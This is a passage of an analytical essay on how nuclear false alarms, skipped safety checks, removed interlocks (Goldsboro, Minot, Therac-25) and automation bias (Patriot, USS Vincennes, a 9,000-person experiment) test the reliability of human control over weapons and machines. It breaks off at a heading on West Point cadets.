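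The Archive's 2012 posting places this call in November 1979, while Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June looks more likely because the hour fits, and the 200 and 2,020 missiles on Strategic Air Command's screen add up to almost exactly the number Brzezinski heard. If the call came in June, an adviser with direct access to the president believed in the attack at about the time the officers at the screens had stopped believing in it. The story is second-hand, and Carter might have asked for confirmation, but it shows how a person can pass on a machine's error after other people have caught it.

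Brown saw the alarms as evidence that human safeguards worked. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticisms the Archive summarises, thought officials were too quick to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the problems lay in how the command system was designed and run. He also argued that the same errors could have turned out worse during serious tension, or if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test. Both men could be right, since people can catch an error that their own organisation made more likely.

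### Sunlight in 1983, a research rocket in 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from a new set of Soviet satellites. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think sunlight caused the warnings. They calculate that the satellite, the missile fields in Montana and the sun were in line that night, so high clouds could have reflected a burst of infrared light into the sensor.

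Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He believed that the United States would start a war with a massive strike, not five missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual. But the radars could not have detected missiles until some minutes after launch, so the lack of a radar detection would have been weak evidence at first.

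Stanislav Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes passed before he knew that nothing had happened. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, an interview 30 years later, he put the odds of a real attack at 50-50 and said that he had never been sure the alarm was false.

It is hard to say how close this came to a launch. Forden and colleagues think the warning may have gone to the General Staff automatically, and say it is unclear who could have ordered a launch at the time. Several layers of command above Petrov also had a chance to spot the error. Soviet forces seem to have planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If so, a wrong report from Petrov would have raised their readiness but not led directly to a launch.

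On 25 January 1995, the Russian warning system misidentified a research rocket. Norwegian and American scientists had launched the four-stage rocket from Norway's coast to study the northern lights. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), officers at the Olenegorsk radar station saw that its height and range resembled those of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The scientists had told dozens of countries about the launch, including Russia, but Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* reports that the notice never reached the radar crews. The Nuclear Museum says a bureaucratic error was probably to blame.

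The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, a former Russian diplomat told Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020). Officials in Moscow soon realised the mistake and stood down. A former CIA official has called the episode the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, but Russian specialists disagree. In the BBC's *Somebody perhaps decided to test us* (2026), the arms researcher Pavel Podvig rates the danger at "three out of 10" and suggests that officials may have staged the briefcase scene the following day. Vladimir Dvorkin, a Russian nuclear expert, saw no danger. Even if the briefcase was opened in response to the warning, Yeltsin still had to decide whether to fire.

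| False alarm | Time taken to recognise the error | What exposed the error | How far it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland radar, 1960 | Short, but no firm figure | Not well documented | A report of an attack |
| Simulated attack, 1979 | Under 6 minutes | No launches on satellites or radars | Senior officers in conference, fighters in the air |
| Faulty chip, 3 June 1980 | Minutes, though the alert lasted 33 | Quiet sensors and conflicting screens | Bomber engines running, and probably a call to Brzezinski |
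| Soviet satellites, 1983 | 23 minutes until Petrov was certain | Too few missiles, then no sign of them on radar | Soviet army headquarters |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Short, but accounts are vague | Probably the rocket's path | By some accounts, Yeltsin's briefcase |

### Why a crisis makes the same alarm harder to dismiss

How far an officer should believe an alarm depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one in 1,000 occasions when there is no attack. If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, Bayes' rule gives the chance afterwards:

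P(attack | alarm) = 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*))

In calm times, *p* might be one in a million. Out of a million such occasions, the system would detect the one real attack and raise about 1,000 false alarms. About 0.1% of alarms would be real, so an officer who assumed that an alarm was false would nearly always be correct.

In a severe crisis, *p* might be one in 100. Over 10,000 such occasions, the system would detect 99 of the 100 attacks and raise about ten false alarms, so the chance that an alarm is real is now about 91%. The system is as accurate as before, but the same reasoning that made its alarms easy to dismiss in calm times is now grounds for believing them.

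A second kind of sensor helps a great deal. The figures here assume that the radars have the same error rates as the satellites and fail independently of them. In a crisis, the chance of a real attack drops from 91% to about 9% if the radars detect nothing when they should, and rises to about 99.99% if they detect missiles. In calm times, even matching alarms from both would raise the chance only from 0.1% to about 50%.

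Petrov's point about the five missiles works the same way. Suppose that one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would look like that. The probability of a real attack would then fall from 91% to about 17%, even without radar. But this depends on Petrov being right about American strategy, and it would not have helped in 1979, when the simulated raid included many missiles.

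These calculations assume that errors are independent, and a crisis can undermine that assumption too. One side's precautions can look to the other like preparations for an attack. After the 1980 alarms, the Archive reports, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might respond to signs of an American alert and set off a chain reaction. An official replied that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. If each side's alert makes the other expect an attack, both will find their next false alarm more believable.

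Even with a 91% chance of attack, a leader whose submarines would survive a first strike could wait for explosions and still retaliate. Waiting would avoid starting a war in the 9% of cases where no attack was coming. It is much less certain that a frightened leader with a few minutes to decide would reason this way.

None of the five alarms came at the peak of a superpower crisis. Petrov's case is more informative than the others because September 1983 was tense, with new American missiles on their way to Europe. The Archive notes that false warnings also occurred during the Cuban missile crisis but remained almost unknown for many years.

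### Submarine B-59

The best-known case from the Cuban missile crisis took place on a Soviet submarine, B-59, and involved no warning system. On 27 October 1962, American ships were dropping small practice charges around the submarine to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow, the heat on board was severe, and its batteries were running low. Washington had told Moscow about the signals it would use, but the crew apparently never received the message.

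Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might have begun and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky then spoke with the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, before deciding to surface. In the popular version, all three officers had to agree to a launch, and Arkhipov alone refused.

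Much of this is disputed. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky gave such an order, and there is little evidence of a formal rule that three officers had to agree. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after a conversation rather than being outvoted two to one. Arkhipov's own recollections focus on what happened after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired close by. A captain could easily have mistaken this for an attack and dived to fight.

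B-59 is still the closest case to a test of human physical control. The crew had the weapon aboard during a real crisis, and by most accounts they did not need a code from shore to fire it. If Orlov is right, a second senior officer made a difference. But Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, just happened to be travelling on that submarine, and he seems to have helped by being calm and respected. A rule that requires two signatures cannot guarantee that the second person will have those qualities.

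### A record without failures

Petrov was judging a report, not deciding whether to turn a launch key. His case supports the idea that people can doubt a machine, but it is little evidence of whether a launch crew would refuse a properly coded order. He also told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues, trained to give and obey orders, would have raised the alarm. He had obvious reasons to think so, and nobody can rerun the night with another officer, although researchers have put volunteers in similar situations. Forden and colleagues report that an investigation followed, in which Petrov believed the investigators were trying to make him a scapegoat. Such treatment is unlikely to encourage other officers to trust their own judgement.

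It is also hard to tell good judgement from a habit of disbelief. Every alarm in the record was false, so an officer who dismissed all of them without looking would have been right every time. Nobody knows how well the people who rejected these warnings would have recognised a genuine attack, because none came. Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one.

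Our survival also makes the historical record harder to interpret. If a single failure would leave nobody to write the history, everyone able to look back will see a perfect record, however reliable people are. Imagine that people catch each dangerous false alarm with probability 99% in one world and 50% in another. Five catches in a row would happen about 95% of the time in the first world and about 3% of the time in the second. Five catches would normally be strong evidence that people are reliable, but survivors in both worlds would see that same record.

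This objection is weaker than it first appears, because some historians would probably survive a nuclear war, and most of the five alarms would probably not have led to war even if the first person had believed them. Bomber crews, senior officers and heads of state could still have prevented a launch. But their involvement also makes each case weaker evidence that one person prevented a war. Even without the survival problem, five successes are too few to rule out a high failure rate.

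We also don't know how many cases there have been, and the Soviet record is even less complete than the American one. The American alarm of 28 May 1980, when Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, was not public until the Archive's 2012 posting.

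## How have human error and accidents weakened physical controls?

Keys, locks and checklists protect a weapon only if people use them as the designers intended, and investigators have repeatedly found that people don't. In a review of Eric Schlosser's history of American nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) wrote that the risks were far greater than officials admitted, because the need to keep weapons ready overrode concern for their safety. The evidence includes not only mistaken sensor alarms but also crews that skipped checks or let them become a formality, and checks that were dropped because someone thought they weren't needed.

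### Checks that people skipped

On 30 August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. Nobody on the aircraft or at either base knew the warheads were there. The Air Force was retiring some of its missiles from Minot and planned to remove the warheads, then fly the missiles south, twelve at a time, on two racks called pylons.

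The *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, traced the mistake to a late change. Staff at Minot decided to swap one pylon for another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. They updated the movement plan but not the crews' daily paperwork, which still listed the original pylon, whose warheads nobody had removed.

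A cruise missile looks the same from the outside whether or not it has a nuclear warhead, so the procedure required four groups to check what was inside: the crew that opened the storage building, the crew that towed the missiles, the crew chief at the aircraft and the aircrew. Any of them could have caught the error. The storage crew did not check properly, and the other three groups did not follow the procedure either. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the officer responsible for the last check looked at only one of the two pylons, the one with the inert missiles.

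The four lapses were related and grew out of shortcuts that predated that day. The storage crew's check should have taken about 45 minutes, with no other work going on, but crews had got into the habit of hitching up the trailer at the same time. Some people told the Board that they did not think "verify" meant physically looking. The base had once marked inert missiles with placards and orange cones, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had also stopped requiring each group to sign for bomber weapons by serial number, although it kept that rule for the warheads of land-based missiles. Each shortcut saved some time and probably looked harmless while the other checks were in place.

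The missiles then sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours, until a crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads. This was the fifth check, and the bomber had already flown across the country. Inspectors should have noticed the bad habits much sooner. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking* reports that Larry Welch, the retired general who led the Board's investigation, told senators that the scope of inspections had become "too thin". Some inspections required a bomber unit to prepare only one aircraft. More inspections were not necessarily the answer, though. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* describes a review about three years later in which the Board found progress and advised the Air Force to inspect its nuclear units less often.

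Nobody tried to arm the missiles, so the flight did not test the locks on the warheads. Custody, an earlier layer of protection, failed because people can't properly guard a weapon they think is a dummy.

### Checks that became a formality

Missile launch officers take a monthly test on their procedures, which commanders are supposed to use to judge whether each officer can be trusted to do the job. In January 2014, the Air Force announced that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing the answers. The base had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014). The investigation eventually covered 100 officers, and the magazine reported that investigators could not substantiate the allegations against nine of them.

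Investigators concluded that 79 officers had behaved unacceptably. According to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*, 28 had both sent and received answers, 30 had received test information, 16 had sent answers or asked for them, and five had known about the cheating without reporting it.

The test failed as a check because commanders cared too much about the scores. The investigation, quoted by the Observer-Reporter, found that leaders pressed young officers for high marks "while tacitly condoning" rule-breaking. Once enough people had the answers, a high score was no longer evidence that an officer knew the material. PBS reported that the Air Force removed nine commanders, including the two heads of the group that oversaw the squadron running the tests. Lowther (2015), a member of a team that studied morale in the missile force, explains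 in *A year later* that the cheating was discovered only when agents found the answers on airmen's phones during a drug investigation. According to Newstalk KGVO, the official report acknowledged that the cheating might otherwise have stayed hidden.

The cheating does not show that these officers could not do their jobs, since someone who would have passed anyway might still cheat to get a perfect score. Poor training would also probably make a crew more likely to fumble a valid order than to launch without one. The cheating is more worrying as evidence about the two-person rule, which relies on one officer to stop another who does something wrong. At Malmstrom, dozens of officers cheated together, and others kept quiet about it. Sharing test answers is far less serious than an unauthorised launch, and officers who did it might well refuse to take part in such a launch. But the case shows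 that colleagues who live and work together can have strong reasons not to report each other.

A confirmation prompt on a computer can also become a formality. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency was running a drill at a change of shift when a warning officer sent the real alert. At 8:07 am, phones across the state displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill.

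The state's own investigation, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), describes how the officer sent the false alert. A drop-down menu offered a test alert, which would go only to the agency, and a live alert, which would go to the public. The officer chose the live alert and clicked "yes" when the computer asked him to confirm. The prompt did not show which alert he was about to send.

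Early reports blamed a slip of the mouse. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the networks that carry such alerts, later concluded that the officer had thought the attack was real. The recording that started the drill began and ended with the word "exercise" repeated three times, but it also contained "this is not a drill". He said he heard only that phrase. The FCC could not interview him (MPR News, 2018), so it could not fully judge his account. His colleagues said he had confused drills with real events at least twice before.

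How to prevent another such alert depends on which version is true. If the officer's hand slipped, a clearer prompt might have stopped him, and Oliveira recommended one that names the live missile alert. But if he believed that a missile was coming, he would have clicked "yes" however clear the prompt was, because he wanted to send the alert.

A second person could have helped in either case. McGinnis (2018), an FCC official, told senators in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, since only one employee thought the attack was real. Hawaii's emergency management agency had no such requirement. The day supervisor was not in the room, because he had misunderstood which shift would take part in the drill. Once the officer clicked to send the alert, broadcasters and phone companies passed it on within seconds, with no more discretion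 to question it than a missile crew has with a valid order.

The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, even though staff were telling callers almost immediately that the alert was false. At 8:12, a colleague told the officer to cancel the alert. He didn't respond, so another colleague took over his mouse and cancelled it. This stopped the alert from reaching more phones but sent nothing to the people who had already seen it. The agency had rehearsed its missile checklist 26 times, but the checklist had no step for correcting a false alert, though some of its planners had already noticed that it needed one. Managers also wrongly believed that they had to consult the federal emergency agency before sending a correction.

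After Hawaii's false ballistic missile alert, the state's Emergency Management Agency took 13 minutes to issue its first public correction, on social media, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The correction to people's phones went out at 8:45. The Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018) gave the state's estimate that a North Korean missile would take about 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, and announced that two people would have to approve every alert and that staff could cancel one within seconds.

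### Safeguards that someone removed

American missile crews now receive the unlock code only with a launch order. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, claimed in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that for years the code had been eight zeros and that every crew knew it. He attributed this to Strategic Air Command, which worried more about locks delaying a valid launch than about a crew launching without permission. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, had believed the locks worked and was shocked to hear otherwise.

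The Air Force denied this, telling Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used" to enable a Minuteman missile (quoted in Commonplace Facts, 2020). Blair (2015) responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. According to the manual in force in 1973, the code dials on the crew's unlocking panel normally stood at 00000000. The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch on the panel but none for changing the dials first. The March 1978 manual includes a step for entering an unlock code, and Blair says no earlier manual mentions one.

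Blair seems to be right about the zeros. A defender of the Air Force could reply that they were only a resting position, since the newer panel had one too. But if the checklist never told crews to change the dials, they would have used the same setting in a war.

The best evidence in the dispute over the code is Strategic Air Command's declassified history of 1977, which describes a programme to remove the "launch enable code" from the launch centres and send it to crews in the launch order instead. Crews must therefore have had the code until then, so it gave little protection against them, whether it was eight zeros or a number that nobody could guess.

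Strategic Air Command made the change because it wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, who would work longer hours but with one officer allowed to sleep during a shift. This would have broken the two-person rule, so it needed a technical safeguard to compensate. Blair says that crews had been sleeping on duty all along and that the Air Force had ignored it. If so, for some years there was often only one officer awake in a room that contained the unlock code, and two of the main safeguards against an unauthorised launch were weak at the same time.

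That officer still could not have launched a missile alone, because a launch also needed the two-key turn and, by the usual account, a vote from a second launch centre. Before 1977, two crews conspiring could have met both requirements, and the code would not have stopped them.

The Therac-25 is a much clearer case of what can happen when designers remove a physical safeguard. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited built the machine to treat cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, using about 100 times the current needed for electron treatment. A turntable had to move the target and a filter into place first. If the strong beam came on without them, the patient would receive an enormous overdose.

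The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine whose predecessors had hardware interlocks that shut off the beam if parts were in the wrong position. Its makers decided that software could do this job and did not duplicate all of the older hardware. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died from them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation of the accidents in 1993.

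In March 1986, an operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and one part of the program did not detect changes made during that time. The screen showed the right treatment, but the beam was at X-ray strength with no target in its path. She triggered the fault only because practice had made her fast enough to finish the correction within those eight seconds.

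After giving a patient an overdose, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain, and a reading that suggested the dose was too small. The operator pressed a key to continue, and the patient received a second overdose. Operators saw such messages often, sometimes dozens in a day, and almost none concerned patient safety. The operator authorised both doses, but the machine displayed false information about what she was authorising.

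The Therac-20, an older machine than the Therac-25, had a similar software fault. When students at a teaching hospital in Chicago entered treatments in unusual ways, its fuses blew and the treatment stopped. Nobody was hurt, because hardware interlocks cut off the beam however the software behaved. The comparison is close to a natural experiment, since a similar error killed patients on the Therac-25, which lacked those interlocks.

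The interlocks had looked unnecessary because when one of them caught a software error, the hospital saw only a blown fuse, replaced it and carried on. After years of safe treatment, the manufacturer could easily conclude that the software was reliable. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. After the accidents, the manufacturer agreed to add independent hardware to shut off the beam.

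### The switch that held at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew members died. The forces of the breakup pulled out one bomb's safety pins, as if the crew had dropped it on a target. Its timers ran, its parachute opened, and when it hit the ground its mechanism sent a firing signal.

A simple electrical switch set to "safe" prevented the bomb from exploding. The switch was a human physical control because a crew member would have had to use the cockpit controls to move it to "arm", and nobody had. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapon safety at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, reviewed the accident in 1969. He counted four safety devices on the bomb and concluded that three had failed to protect it.

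The second bomb's parachute did not open, and the bomb broke apart when it hit a muddy field. Recovery workers were alarmed to find its switch at "arm". Investigators later found that the impact had turned the switch's indicator without closing the electrical contacts.

Both bombs stayed safe, but Jones thought it too generous to credit the design. The cockpit control moved the switch by sending it an electric current, and he feared that a short circuit during the break-up could have done the same. The worry was reasonable, as the same type of switch had operated by accident in some 30 other incidents, according to Charlie Burks, another Sandia safety engineer. A stray current could therefore bypass the need for a person to operate the switch. American designers have since had to meet numerical limits on the chance of an accidental detonation.

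Minuteman missiles had a comparable weakness when they entered service in 1962. Blair quotes a crew manual from that year about an alarm that meant roughly half the conditions for a launch were met. One more error or malfunction could then start the countdown. Crews could prevent this for about two hours and 40 minutes by recalibrating the missile. After that, Blair says, the remaining plan was to park a truck in neutral on the silo's lid, in the hope that it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid slid open. He says this happened several times during the Cold War, sometimes because of a false reading. Blair quotes the manual for the alarm but cites no document for his account of the truck.

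### How much the lack of a disaster proves

None of these nuclear cases ended in a launch or a nuclear explosion. Defenders of the system can reasonably say that it has many layers because designers expect people to make mistakes and don't want one mistake to be enough to cause either outcome. By this argument, a list of failed checks is misleading unless it also includes the checks that worked.

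| Case | What limited the harm | Planned safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Minot to Barksdale | A crew at Barksdale checked the missiles | Yes, though after the flight |
| Malmstrom cheating | Agents searched phones in a drug investigation | No |
| Hawaii alert | Staff posted corrections and answered calls | No, they improvised |
| Unlock codes in launch centres | Two-key turn and a second centre's vote | Yes |
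| Goldsboro | A switch that only the cockpit was meant to move | Yes |
| Therac-25 | A hospital physicist reproduced the fault after two accidents | No |

The argument holds fairly well for the nuclear weapons themselves. At Goldsboro and in the launch centres, a deliberately designed safeguard was still in place. An unauthorised launch would also have needed several further steps in every case. The Minot crew had live missiles but no order to use them, and cheating on a test did not enable the Malmstrom officers to launch anything.

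The case for layered checks is weaker when a single cause can defeat several of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four checks at Minot misses a live warhead one time in ten. If the misses are unrelated, all four checks fail together once in 10,000 times. Now suppose that on one occasion in 50, everyone is so sure the missiles are inert that nobody really looks. All four checks then fail about once in 50 times, which is 200 times as often. Multiplying the four error rates would therefore greatly overstate the system's safety. At Minot, the paperwork gave every crew the same false belief that the missiles were inert.

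Having several checks can also weaken each of them. A tow crew that knows three other groups will check the missiles has less reason to check carefully, and a manager who sees four checks may decide that a signature is a waste of time. The weakness then stays hidden until every check fails at once. The Defense Science Board reported that the Pentagon had received credible warnings about declining attention to nuclear weapons for at least a decade before the Minot flight, with little lasting response. The lack of an accident probably made those warnings easier to ignore.

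More recent figures are hard to interpret. Blair cites a list, released under the Freedom of Information Act, of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, ranging from mechanical faults to deliberate violations of safety rules. Most may have been trivial, and a long list could be a good sign, because small faults are more likely to be fixed if people report them. The total alone does not show how many safeguards remained in each case.

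The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had no independent physical safeguard to stop the beam when its software failed, and patients died from the kind of error that had only blown a fuse on an older machine. The nuclear record is reassuring to the extent that weapons still have independent physical safeguards of the older kind. It is much less reassuring about safeguards that consist only of instructions, because crews at Minot stopped following theirs and nobody noticed. These failures were also all accidental, whereas someone interfering deliberately could look for the days and places where people had stopped checking.

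## Do people judge independently when machines prepare the decision?

The radiotherapy operator in Texas who gave a patient two overdoses pressed the key herself both times, but her only information about the dose came from a screen that was wrong. Military officers can be in a similar position. A launch key ensures that a person acts, but it adds little protection if a machine has supplied all the information and the person has no reason or time to doubt it. Accidents and experiments suggest that people sometimes question machines, and that they also sometimes disregard machines that are right. Training and having another source to check both seem to affect how often they do either.

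### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a driver overlooks a road closure that the satnav didn't show. In an error of commission, a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, as when a driver follows the satnav into a river.

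The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people choose their own judgement over a machine's output even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable.

A single accident can't prove either bias. Someone who follows a machine that is right 99 times in 100 is behaving sensibly, even when it is wrong. Calling the behaviour biased requires knowing how accurate the machine usually is and what else the person could have checked.

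People can become worse at catching a machine's errors when the machine is reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a poor machine is wrong one time in ten and its operator catches half of the errors, so about 5% of final decisions are wrong. A better machine is wrong one time in 1,000, but its operator has stopped paying attention and catches only one error in 20, so about 0.1% of final decisions are wrong. The better machine is far safer overall, but its operator contributes almost nothing to that safety. If a fault or an enemy makes the better machine fail on a particular day, its operator will probably miss the failure, while the poor machine's operator would have an even chance of catching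 it.

### Patriot crews in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them from the ground. On 23 March, a battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait hit a British Tornado carrying two crew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. On 2 April, a battery misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as an enemy projectile. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* reports that an operator fired two missiles at it, killing the pilot.

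The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators were "trained to trust the system's software". This made sense for the war Patriot's designers expected, in which many missiles would arrive at once and a crew that stopped to think might die. In Iraq, however, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while American and allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

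Real attacks were rare, so Patriot's warnings were less trustworthy than its accuracy would suggest, as with nuclear alarms in calm times. Suppose Patriot recognised every missile and misclassified only one in 10,000 friendly flights as a missile. Over the campaign, it would have labelled about 13 objects as missiles, four of them friendly aircraft. An operator who knew that the software classified 99.99% of friendly flights correctly could easily overlook that nearly a third of its missile warnings were false.

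The operators had one piece of information that the software apparently did not use. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that the coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft had to be American or British. An operator judging independently might have thought of this and hesitated. But each battery also had to defend itself against missiles that home in on radars, and a crew that hesitated over one of those could be killed.

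Crews who doubted the screen had few ways to check it. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Links to other radars were weak, and the Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, describes the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures. That seems fairer than blaming the operators for automation bias, since they seem to have done largely what the Army had taught them to do. Kahn and colleagues similarly distinguish an individual's bias from a procedure that tells people to trust an algorithm more than they should, and they hold senior commanders responsible for such procedures.

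Less automation would also have had drawbacks. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage. People also misidentified targets. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that looked like an enemy missile site. The Board recommended giving operators more control over major actions, which would need new software, displays and training. Telling crews to be more sceptical would not alone have given them a way to check the system's identifications.

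### A crew that did not look at the right number

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf. *Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655* reports that all 290 people on board died. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and displays their movements, had correct data, but the crew acted contrary to it.

The most detailed source is the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that Iran's military also used. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that equipment fell over in the control room.

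The crew's first error, identifying the airliner as an F-14 fighter, began with a misleading display. Aircraft carry transponders that answer radio queries with a code, and a sailor queried the new contact with a device separate from Aegis. He had to move the device's listening area by hand to follow an aircraft, but he left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, and he announced that the contact was an F-14. Aegis had recorded only the airliner's civilian code. An officer ordered a check of the flight schedule, but the sailor who checked it found no matching flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, a difference in time zones and the flight's delay.

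The second error is harder to explain. Aegis showed the airliner climbing steadily throughout. In the last minute or so, a crew member repeatedly called out that it was descending towards the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The air defence officer passed this on to the captain, Will Rogers, without looking at the altitude on his own console. That officer later said of his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them." The large screens that Rogers used did not show altitude, and he normally relied on what his officers told him. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

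About seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire, and Rogers knew of the possible threat for only about the last four. Navy medical staff who studied the crew suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are already sure what is happening distort new information to fit. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data.

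Aegis recorded a correct altitude and a civilian code for the airliner, but a person still had to work out what they meant. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify types of aircraft. Kahn and colleagues therefore go too far when they present the case as algorithm aversion and write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected this. The crew also doesn't seem to have weighed the altitude and rejected it, since the people advising the captain trusted each other and didn't look at it.

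Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was close, was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. If Crowe is right, better use of the machine might not have saved the airliner. His endorsement defended the captain and put most of the blame on Iran, so his view may call for some caution.

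The Vincennes case suggests that involving more people does not always make a decision safer. Three others in the control room supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently. The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate nearby, had judged the same aircraft to be no threat to his own ship. His assessment was probably more independent, because he had a different crew and consoles and was under less pressure, but it did not affect the decision on the Vincennes.

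### An experiment with 9,000 people

We can't tell from accidents how often people defer to machines, because nobody records the times when an operator gets it right. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this on about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and ten or seven seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described this adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training"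 or as still being tested and trained. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

People changed their answers in about 23% of the rounds with advice. They were most likely to change them when the advice came from a well-trained human analyst. When the adviser was still in training, people were more willing to listen to the AI than to the human.

Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. People with moderate scores were the most likely to change their answer on an AI's advice, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the lowest scores and 16% for those with the highest. The researchers liken this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

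These differences are only a few percentage points, and the right-hand end of the curve is based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale that runs to 1, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the 23% includes people who corrected an error because of good advice. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance, and it is reasonable to take advice when you are guessing. They also had no way of knowing that the design made the advice wrong about half the time, even from an adviser with "extensive testing and training".

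Whether people changed their answers at the right times is a better sign of good judgement. Horowitz and Kahn examined this among participants who had done badly in practice, counting only changes made on an AI's advice that corrected an error or introduced one. About 50% of these changes were corrections among people who knew least about AI, compared with nearly 70% among those who knew most. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad, though this too relies on the small group with high scores.

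### West Point cadets

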